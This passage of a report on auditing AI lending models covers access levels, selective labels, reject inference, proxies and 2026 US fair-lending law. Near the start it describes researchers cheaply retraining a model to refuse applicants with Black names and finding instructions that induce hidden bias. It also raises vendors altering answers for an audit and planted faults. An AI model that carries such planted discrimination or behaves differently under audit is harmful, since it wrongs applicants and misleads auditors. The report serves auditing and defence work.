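The largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider the applicant's name, and a careful lender would notice those instructions. The third run is more worrying because its instructions referred to "professional pedigree", which might look like ordinary business language. For less than a dollar, the researchers also trained the model to refuse applicants with Black names by changing 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters. This shows how cheaply someone could corrupt the model, but it doesn't prove that the model was already inclined to discriminate, because the training explicitly rewarded discrimination.

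*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* concludes that audits of outputs are insufficient. But its search for harmful instructions used only the model's approval probabilities, so an auditor who can see these and edit the instructions could run the same search without further access to the model's internals. The lender should treat the internal difference as a weakness, not as discrimination that has already occurred. It should restrict who can change the instructions and include plausible rewordings in its matched-pair tests. If a vendor doesn't let the auditor edit the instructions, the case for examining the internals is stronger.

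### How much access to ask for

A vendor may refuse to release its weights because a competitor could copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run their own analyses on the model without downloading it. Auditors could develop these analyses on a mock model first. They could also work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. However, designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem, because someone could use certain combinations of internal information to reconstruct the weights.

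The auditor can also offer to accept a substitute for internal access. More queries work well for measuring an approval gap, but poorly for deciding whether a single answer is genuine. The lender should therefore list its questions before negotiating with a vendor. The table shows the least access needed to answer each one, although more access may give a quicker or more certain answer.

| Audit question | Least access needed |
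|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ between groups by more than the tolerance? | Black-box, plus each applicant's group |
| Does changing only the name change the decision? | Black-box |
| Has the vendor altered its answers for the audit? | Black-box, plus verified answers that ordinary users received |
| Does the score ever fall when income rises? | Grey-box: scores |
| Is a single reported decision genuine, if there is nothing to compare it with? | Grey-box: scores and hidden layers, which give only a probability |
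| Is a language model's reply a known kind of lie? | Black-box for a rough answer; grey-box, with one hidden layer, for a better one |
| Could group information inside the model change a decision? | White-box, or an interface that lets the auditor alter internal states |
| Could a little retraining make the model discriminate? | White-box, or an interface for retraining |
| Did the model or a separate filter cause a wrong refusal? | Outside-the-box: the system's design and records of each part's output |
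| Did the model train on the auditor's test cases? | Outside-the-box: training data |
| Did the developer know about a fault before release? | Outside-the-box: internal test results and documents |
| Is the model free of planted faults? | No level of access can guarantee an answer |

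## Auditing a credit scoring model

Even with white-box access to a credit scoring model, an auditor can't tell whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The auditor has to work around several gaps like this in the information about applicants.

### How a score becomes a decision

A scoring model first turns an applicant's records into numbers. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a year of bank account activity, which the model might reduce to average income, how much that income varies, regular commitments, overdraft frequency and the money usually left each month. It then compares this combination with the records of past borrowers and returns a probability of default.

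Suppose past borrowers with a certain income and debts repaid 24 times for every default, so a similar applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting. If each recent late payment halves the odds of repayment, one late payment lowers them to 12 to 1 and raises her chance of default to 7.7%. A second raises it to 14.3%.

The lender then needs a cut-off. If it earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even at the probability p where

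(1 − p) × 300 = p × 3,000, so p = 300 ÷ 3,300 = 9.1%

A credit scoring model might lead a lender to approve an applicant with one late payment and refuse her with two. The auditor should test the model's predicted probabilities as well as the decisions, because a lender that changes its interest rate may also move its cut-off for approval. The gap in approval rates between two groups can then change even though the model hasn't.

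### Selective labels

The lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Take 10,000 past applicants, of whom the lender approved 6,000. Of these, 5%, or 300 people, defaulted. Nobody knows how the other 4,000 would have done. If between 5% and 40% of them would have defaulted, the calculation is:

- Fewest defaults: 300 + 0.05 × 4,000 = 500, or 5% of all applicants
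- Most defaults: 300 + 0.40 × 4,000 = 1,900, or 19% of all applicants

More records of the same kind don't help. With a million applicants and the same rates, the range would still be 5% to 19%.

The auditor can narrow the range only by assuming more or by getting outcomes for some of the refused applicants. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, states the assumption as a limit Γ on how much the odds of default can differ between approved and refused people with the same recorded details. If a share p of the approved people defaulted, the share of the refused who would have defaulted lies between

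p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp)

With p at 5% and Γ at 2, that is between 2.6% and 9.5%. The auditor has to justify Γ from outside knowledge, since past loans contain no evidence about it. But an explicit limit lets the lender see how much a conclusion depends on the assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) set similar limits for a personal loan score, and the resulting bounds on the score's error were still narrow enough to be informative.

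Selective labels don't affect the approval gap, which needs only decisions. They can make the equal opportunity gap almost useless. Here are two groups with the approval rates used earlier, again assuming that 5% to 40% of refused applicants would have defaulted:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 620 | 550 |
| Approved and repaid | 590 | 520 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 228 to 361 | 270 to 428 |
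| Approval rate among all who would repay | 62% to 72% | 55% to 66% |

The equal opportunity gap could be anything from 4 points in favour of group 2 to 17 points in favour of group 1. An auditor who calculated it from approved borrowers alone would get zero, because the lender approved all of them.

### Reject inference

Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. A simple version sorts applicants by predicted risk and assumes that, within each band, the refused would have defaulted as often as the approved. For the 10,000 applicants, it might look like this:

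| Predicted risk | Approved | Default rate | Refused | Estimated defaults among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,700 | 2% | 300 | 6 |
| Medium | 1,900 | 6% | 1,100 | 66 |
| High | 400 | 28% | 2,600 | 728 |

This adds up to 800 defaults, or 20% of the refused applicants, and an overall default rate of 11%.

Most of that estimate depends on the 400 high-risk people whom the lender approved. If loan officers approved them because of a reassuring letter from an employer, they were probably safer than the 2,600 whom the lender refused, which would make 728 too low. The method works only if the recorded details account for everything that affected both the lender's decision and repayment, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". This is plausible when one documented model made every decision, but it fails when staff overrule the model based on information that was not among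 its inputs, such as a court judgment for debt.

A variant called parcelling lets the analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones in the same band. Raising every default rate in the table by half gives 1,200 defaults among the refused and an overall rate of 15%. The analyst has to choose the increase, and the lender's records can't show whether it is right. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit from these methods to pure chance, while others consider them good practice that can moderately improve a model.

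More elaborate methods are meant to estimate the difference between approved and refused applicants from the lender's own data. They need a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the approval decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written about a German bank. The bank had received 9,780 applications and approved 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study had relied on the number of months at the current address, which had almost no effect on approval but also almost no connection with default. The data were compatible with odds of approval anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times as high for a good borrower as for a bad one with the same recorded details.

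None of the bank's 13 characteristics would have worked, and neither would any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million applications to the US platform LendingClub. He also proves that a lender shouldn't expect to find one that works, because it must have had no influence on the decision, and a scorecard built to predict default will use any characteristic that helps it do so. The exceptions are characteristics that help predict default in a way the scorecard can't represent, for example if both very low and very high values are risky and the scorecard allows only straight-line effects.

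So the auditor is better off looking elsewhere for evidence of whether refused applicants would have repaid. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed the credit reports of people whom mortgage lenders had refused and used their repayment of other debts as a substitute. This method covers only people who had other debts, and someone may treat a phone bill differently from a mortgage. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If applications reach loan officers at random, a lenient officer's borrowers include people whom a strict one would have refused. A lender that uses a single model for every decision has no such variation.

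If outcomes are expensive to look up, the auditor should choose carefully which ones to check. Mansouri prioritizes people by how uncertain their outcome is and how much it would change the model's measured losses, relative to the cost of looking it up. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of them, choosing this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

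### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can also find out how refused applicants would repay by lending to some of them. Suppose it draws 200 at random from those that its model refuses, approves them all, and 50 default. That is 25%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) = 0.06, or 6 points

The default rate among refused applicants is therefore between 19% and 31%. This puts the overall rate between 10.6% and 15.4%, a much narrower range than the earlier 5% to 19%, but both reject inference estimates, 11% and 15%, are still possible.

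At $3,000 per default, the 50 defaults cost $150,000. The 150 people who repay bring in $45,000 at $300 each, so the net cost is $105,000. Halving the margin of error would take 800 loans and about $600,000 in defaults. The lender can reduce the cost by giving applicants near the cut-off a higher chance of approval than applicants far below it, as long as everyone has some chance and the auditor weights the results accordingly. Offering smaller loans would also save money, but people may repay $500 more reliably than $5,000.

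Monedo, an online lender, ran an experiment of this kind with small loans in Spain. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) analysed 59,593 applications to the company. Monedo had accepted 39,579 of them in the usual way, rejected 18,047 and approved 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Borrowers missed payments for at least three consecutive months on 39% of the loans accepted in the usual way and 66% of those approved at random.

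The random sample also allowed the researchers to check how far ordinary tests of a model go wrong. Testing a new model only on accepted loans misjudged its AUROC, here its ability to rank defaulters as riskier than repayers, by about 0.12. Giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the whole applicant population didn't help. A third method did much better, with an error of about 0.01:

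1. For each refused applicant, the old model's score supplies a probability of default.
2. The computer assigns the applicant a random outcome with that probability.
3. The analyst calculates AUROC on the accepted and refused applicants together.
4. The analyst repeats this with new random outcomes until the average settles.

This method adds no losses from bad loans, so any lender that keeps its old scores can try it. It worked well at Monedo partly because the company's approvals were fully automated, which makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. In simulations where staff overruled the model based on hidden information, the method became less accurate but was still more accurate than a test on accepted loans alone.

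Using reject inference to train a better model helped less. Kozodoi and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.798 to 0.817 with their own method, while established methods raised it by at most about 0.006. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered AUROC to 0.668. They conclude that lenders can gain more by correcting their tests than by correcting their training data.

Random approval may also be unfair to borrowers who are likely to default. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at a phone-based lender in Nigeria, which set out to approve half of 46,937 applicants regardless of their credit score. In a survey of 1,618 people about three months later, random approval had clearly improved reported well-being, mainly by reducing depression, and had no large effect on income or spending. But the first loans were worth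 only about $3 to $35. A default on a loan of several thousand dollars could do much more damage, so a lender that approves applicants at random should cap the loan amounts and be lenient in collecting them.

The Nigerian trial also had gaps that an auditor should expect elsewhere. The lender could still refuse anyone whose application looked fraudulent, so the results don't cover those people. About 15% of the applicants the lender approved never took out a loan. At that rate, 200 random approvals would produce only about 170 outcomes.

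### Outcomes that arrive late

Even for approved borrowers, defaults take months to appear. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which builds two example scorecards, counts a borrower as in default when a payment is more than 90 days overdue. If the first instalment is due after a month, nobody can default under this definition until about the fourth month. A borrower who has paid on time for three months may still default later, so an auditor who counts her as a success will make the model appear to overestimate the risk of default.

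The auditor can make an early estimate from the timing of past defaults. Suppose the model forecasts that 5% of 6,000 new loans, or 300, will default within a year. On older loans, 30% of first-year defaults had happened by the end of month six, so the auditor expects 90 by then. If there are 120, the auditor would project 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400 defaults for the year, or 6.7%. The margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the final rate will probably be between 5.5% and 7.9%. The lender's plan allows the actual rate to differ from the forecast by one percentage point, which puts the upper limit at 6%. Because part of the likely range is below that limit, the early figures suggest a problem but don't prove that the model has failed. The estimate also assumes that defaults arrive at the same pace as before.

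Lenders also measure default over different periods. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses data on whether borrowers defaulted within five months. A model can predict early default well and still miss borrowers who default in the second year, so the auditor should choose a period that matches the length of the loans.

Another difficulty is that a bad score can help cause the default it predicts, for example by making credit more expensive. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured this effect in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, using a US scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. People whose inquiries fall just outside the window get a lower score, although their records are practically the same as those of people just inside it. One extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Among people with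 past problems on their records, it raised defaults over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points. People with clean records were unaffected.

For people with past problems, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. An auditor who sees low-scoring borrowers default as predicted may therefore count defaults that the model helped cause as evidence of its accuracy. Measures of how well a score separates defaulters from repayers, such as AUROC, have this weakness.

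### Estimating who belongs to which group

US lenders are generally not allowed to collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so an auditor measuring the gap in approval rates between racial groups often has to estimate each applicant's race.

One common method combines surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 2, and members of group 2 are three times as likely as members of group 1 to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she belongs to group 2 are

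(0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 3 = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%

The auditor might then assign her to group 2 because that is the more likely answer. Some of these assignments will be wrong, and the errors distort the gap. Let a be the share of people assigned to group 1 who really belong to it, and b the same share for group 2. If the errors have nothing to do with who gets approved, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

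With a at 95% and b at 75%, the multiplier is 0.70. The lender's 7-point gap shrinks to 4.9 points, just inside a 5-point tolerance. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.92, above the 0.90 threshold. The model passes two tests it should have failed because some people were assigned to the wrong group.

The auditor can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.70, but that also divides the margin of error by 0.70. With 400 people assigned to each group, the margin grows from 6.8 points to about 9.7.

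Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose two-thirds of group 2 live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group 2, and the lender approves 50% of them. The other third live in mixed areas, and the lender approves 65% of them. The true approval rate for group 2 is 55%. If the method identifies only the first set, the measured rate is 50%, and the gap appears to be 12 points or slightly more instead of 7. Giving each applicant a probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to a single group, makes the results less abrupt but doesn't remove this kind of error.

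To remedy this, an independent body could ask a random sample of several hundred applicants, both approved and refused, which group they belong to. It would compare their answers with the estimates and give the auditor only the error rates. It needs to report these separately for approved and refused applicants, because the simple correction fails if the rates differ.

An auditor may have consumers' postcodes but not their names or addresses. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, set out a method for this case, using VantageScore, a leading US credit score, and data on about 500,000 consumers in North Carolina. They test whether scores vary with the racial make-up of each ZIP code after allowing for the consumers' credit records. They measure that make-up among both residents and mortgage applicants, because people who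 apply for credit may differ from their neighbours.

A pattern across areas doesn't prove a pattern among individuals, though. Scores might be lower in areas with many Black residents because everyone there has a lower score, including white residents. In a 1980 case over Amoco's credit cards, a chart plotting acceptance rates against the racial make-up of Atlanta's ZIP codes didn't persuade a US court.

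### Proxies

Postcodes are also a problem inside the model because they can act as proxies, which are inputs that give the model information about group membership without naming the group.

Suppose 80% of borrowers in postcode A belong to group 1, and 80% of those in postcode B belong to group 2. In both postcodes, 4% of group 1 and 8% of group 2 default. The overall default rate is 4.8% in A and 7.2% in B. A model that is not given borrowers' groups will still treat B as riskier and lower the credit scores of everyone who lives there.

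The auditor can expose this by comparing default rates between postcodes within each group. Here the difference disappears, so the postcode was only standing in for the group. If people in B defaulted more often within both groups, perhaps because a large local employer had closed, the postcode would also carry information beyond group membership. Most real inputs do both to some degree, so removing every input that correlates with group would leave the lender with very little information for predicting default.

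The number of possible proxies is growing. Bauer and colleagues contrast the few variables in traditional scores, such as income, employment and repayment history, with the behavioural and digital records that lenders can now use. Sandy and colleagues cite a study in which details such as an applicant's type of computer and form of email address predicted repayment better than a traditional credit score. Each of these details is correlated with at least one of race, sex and age, though none states them directly.

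Leaving sensitive attributes out of a credit scoring model is not enough to prevent unequal outcomes. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. The models received no sensitive attributes, but a logistic regression still had an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by ethnicity and social position, and an equal opportunity gap of 16.5 points. A neural network predicted default better than the regression, with an AUROC of 0.792 compared with 0.734, but its adverse impact ratio was lower, at 0.58. The neural network is more flexible, so it may have been better at picking up proxies for the sensitive attributes.

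A ratio of 0.58 is a large disparity, but it isn't enough to determine whether the lender has discriminated. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and uses "discrimination" only for cases that are also judged unacceptable in light of norms and context.

### Two American investigations

In 2019 a software developer complained publicly that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, and analysed its data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department reported in 2021 that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and that it had found no unlawful discrimination. But it criticised the companies' customer service and lack of transparency.

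The complaint was a good reason to investigate the model but weak evidence about it, because the couple weren't a matched pair, even though they looked like one. Two people can share a household income and have very different credit histories, for example if one holds the accounts and the other is only an authorised user.

The Department compared people with similar credit characteristics to test whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. If women have thinner credit histories because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names, the Department's method would treat their lower credit limits as justified, while an unadjusted comparison would count them as part of the gap between men and women. Upstart's monitor used unadjusted gaps, so the two investigations could have reached different conclusions from the same data.

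The Upstart case began with a matched-pair test. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, obtained loan quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The test needed only black-box access, and it showed that the applicant's university affected the price. It couldn't show how often real Black applicants were disadvantaged, or whether a different model would treat them better. To answer those questions, the independent monitor needed Upstart's loan records and the ability to train new models.

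### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An audit of one model can establish that its adverse impact ratio is too low, but not whether the lender could have done better. To answer that, the lender has to extend the audit to models that it hasn't used:

1. The developers train a range of alternatives by removing suspected proxies, changing the weight of each training example or altering the model's settings.
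2. The auditor runs the same held-out applications through every alternative and records its adverse impact ratios and expected loan losses.
3. The lender discards any alternative that exceeds the loss it agreed to accept before the search.
4. The auditor retests the best of the rest on applications that played no part in the search. The winner among 100 candidates will owe some of its lead to luck.

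Black-box access is enough for the second and fourth steps. The first needs the developer's cooperation.

Alcarva tried two ways of producing alternative models. The first, reweighing, weights the training data to remove the connection between group and repayment. Suppose 20% of past borrowers belong to group 2, and 90% of all borrowers repaid. If group and repayment were unrelated, 18% of borrowers would be group 2 members who repaid. If the actual figure is 17%, each of them gets a weight of 18 ÷ 17, or 1.06. Group 2 members who defaulted then make up 3% of borrowers instead of the expected 2%, so each gets a weight of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains another model to guess each applicant's group from the credit model's output, and penalises the credit model when the guesses are correct.

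Reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing gave a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765. A lender using the plain logistic regression could have switched to the adversarially debiased model and had more accurate and less unequal results. Both ratios would pass a 0.80 threshold but fail a 0.90 threshold.

These results come from one lender, and the accuracy figures may not hold for people it refused. Reweighing trains the model as if the groups repaid equally often. If they don't, its default probabilities may be too low for one group and too high for the other, so the auditor should compare forecasts with outcomes within each group.

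Selective labels make the third step hard. Suppose the lender approves 30,000 of its 50,000 applicants a year, and 5% of those approved default, for a loss of $4.5 million. Its plan accepts an alternative model if losses rise by no more than 2%, which is $90,000, or 30 defaults. One alternative refuses 1,000 people whom the present model approves and approves 1,000 others instead. The lender knows from experience that about 80 of the first group would default, so the alternative meets the limit only if no more than 110 of the second group do, a default rate of 11%. But the lender has always refused applicants like those in the second group, so it has no record of how often they default.

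*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* examined this problem with simulated outcomes based on real loan applications. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications but received 19.7% of funded loans. Evaluating the candidate models on funded applicants alone gave misleading results, so a search that relies on such evaluations can pick the wrong model. The Upstart monitor's comparison had the same weakness.

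Random approvals would give the lender some evidence. If it had approved 200 people like the newcomers and 10% had defaulted, the true rate would be between about 6% and 14%, a range too wide to tell whether the alternative meets the 11% limit. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 such loans, more than three years' worth of newcomers. The lender can't verify a 2% limit this precisely before it switches models. It could instead agree on a larger limit, or introduce the alternative for a random share of applicants and set in advance the number of defaults at which it would stop.

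## What lending law requires

Until July 2026, a US lender risked breaking federal law if it could have used an equally good model with a smaller approval gap between groups but didn't. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) no longer considers this a violation of the main federal law on credit discrimination. It can still be illegal for some loans and in some states, so the lender has to know which laws apply before deciding which audit results it needs.

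### The end of the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination against loan applicants on grounds such as race, sex, age and religion. Regulation B, which the CFPB writes, sets out how lenders must comply. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B referred to a three-step "effects test" for disparate impact. A challenger first had to show that a neutral-looking practice harmed a protected group disproportionately. The lender could then defend the practice as a legitimate business need. The lender would still lose if another practice could meet that need about as well with less harm. An auditor could supply evidence at every step, from the gap in approval rates between groups to the results of alternative models.

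The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a claim under Regulation B now requires proof of intentional discrimination. Proxies are still illegal if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group. This ban would not normally cover a lender whose model learned from old loans that postcodes predict default, even if the postcodes were only standing in for race.

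The CFPB argues that Regulation B has to follow the wording of ECOA, the statute it implements, and that this outweighs the interests of people who relied on the old interpretation. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims over housing in 2015, it relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which describes an effect. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and has no such phrase. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau also notes that the Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every anti-discrimination law.

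NCLC replies that by 1971 the Court had already interpreted similar wording in employment law to cover effects, and that congressional committees wrote in their reports that they wanted the same approach for credit. Congress has since amended ECOA several times without rejecting the effects test. The CFPB's textual argument is reasonable, but this history seriously weakens it.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing among other things that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Alliance's lawyers include Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development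 association filed the second suit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC helps represent the plaintiffs in that suit, so its reading of the law is also an argument for one side.

Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. But a lender that stops measuring approval gaps now would have to rebuild its tests if the effects test returned.

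Matched pairs have become more useful as evidence under ECOA than gaps in approval rates between groups, because they can show that a model reacts to a sign of group membership. Software has no intentions, though, so a court would have to consider what the lender's staff knew and wanted. US courts usually require more than proof that the lender knew a practice harms a group. Still, a lender that found such a result and released the model anyway would have difficulty explaining that decision, which gives lenders a reason not to run the test.

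The same CFPB rule made two changes that affect what a lender can do about a gap. A for-profit lender can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme. The ban on discouraging people from applying now covers only statements and images, not practices such as choosing who sees an advertisement. An audit of applications can't detect people excluded this way, because they never apply.

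### Where disparate impact still counts

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other home-related credit, which NCLC notes includes loans to improve or maintain a home. The Act may therefore cover a loan to repair a roof, even if the lender offers only personal loans. The auditor should calculate approval gaps for home improvement and maintenance loans separately. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's ruling that the Act allows these claims.

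For other loans, whether the law covers disparate impact depends on the state. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and courts or regulators in some states apply it to disparate impact. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The CFPB's interpretation of ECOA doesn't bind a state court interpreting its own state's law.

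The 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest suggests what a state may expect of lenders. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. An auditor could have found the immigration rule with a single matched pair of applications, but finding the effect of the college default rate required comparing results across groups. The settlement requires Earnest to carry out the fair-lending tests that the state accused it of neglecting. A lender with customers in Massachusetts would be unwise to stop testing, even though the settlement isn't a precedent and came a year before the CFPB's rule took effect.

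### Giving reasons for a refusal

The CFPB left the duty to give reasons unchanged. A US lender must normally tell an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy Regulation B. The reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. According to the official interpretations, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

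These interpretations accept two methods of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. Here is an example of the first method:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
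|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Length of borrowing history | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Income | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Late payments | 50 | 55 | 5 |

The main reasons are her debts and her short borrowing history.

If a model adds up points for each factor, an auditor who can see only the scores can still produce this list. The auditor replaces the applicant's debts with those of someone just above the cut-off, which changes the applicant's score by exactly the difference in their points for debts. Averaging this change over a sample of such people gives the shortfall. A list reconstructed from queries in this way can meet the duty.

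It's much less certain for a model in which the effect of one factor depends on others. The interpretations also allow other methods that give substantially similar results, but the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested often gave different reasons from one another when applied to complex models. A letter based on a surrogate would be inaccurate if it cited years at an address when the original model used age, however well the surrogate predicted that model's decisions.

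Language models can also write fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found unfounded references to credit history and the vague reason "Other", neither of which would satisfy Regulation B. The lender can test a stated reason by improving that factor in the application and running it again, though the decision may stay the same even if the factor contributed to it.

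An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a lender refuses an applicant over rental history from a credit reporting agency, it must name the agency, and she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors. If the history came directly from her landlord, she has to ask what kind of information the lender used. The article also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies. An auditor with only black-box access can find out that rental history affects decisions but not where the lender got it.

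### What US bank supervisors ask for

Fair-lending law protects applicants, while bank supervisors' guidance on models addresses model risk, which it defines as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011 called SR 11-7. In an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

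The guidance keeps three parts of model validation:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions and data. Where theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as forecast and actual defaults.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank keeps checking that the model performs as expected.

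Input-output tests can provide most of the evidence for the second and third parts. They are especially useful for models bought from a vendor, because the supervisors still recommend both parts when the bank can't see the code. To assess conceptual soundness, the bank also needs documents about how the developers built the model.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the new guidance drops the 2011 version's detailed discussion of verifying computer code and analysing overrides, where staff reverse the model's decision. An auditor should do both anyway, because the Equifax fault was in code on a live server and overrides affect whether reject inference works. The supervisors also put less emphasis on separating validators from developers, although they still want critical review by people independent enough to be objective.

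The guidance is not compulsory, and supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. A lender that decides 50,000 personal loan applications a year may be far smaller, or may not be a bank.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), because the supervisors consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a conventional scoring model but not a language model that reads applicants' letters, although the latter is harder to test. The supervisors advise banks to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes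 this approach for leaving bankers to work out the difficult questions themselves.

The OCC addressed part of this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and has examiners look more closely at uses with serious consequences. It sets no requirements for banks, but they may define what a system is allowed to do, monitor rare but harmful failures as well as average performance, and test more rigorously when the stakes are higher.

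Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI framework for banks three weeks later. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group said the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are responsible for their bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

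The complaint about boards is only partly fair. Morrison Foerster describes an oversight section under which the board and senior managers may, but need not, set a risk appetite for AI and name the executives responsible. The charge of inconsistency has some support, since under the framework's instructions to examiners, banks also need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. Better Markets has called for an explanation of every adverse AI decision and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already largely guarantees the explanations. The audits would be the bigger change because they could show whether those explanations are accurate.

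Bankers have a reasonable case for lighter rules. The head of the American Bankers Association said that the 2011 guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty", according to RiskTemplate (2026). Some banks had reviewed continuously changing models on a fixed annual schedule, which checks them too rarely and wastes effort when applied to stable models. The OCC also wants to reduce "unnecessary burden" (OCC, 2026) and match oversight to risk. This is a good argument for flexible timing but a weak one for leaving language models out, since a refused applicant faces the same consequences whichever kind of model the bank used.

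### The European Union and the UK

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

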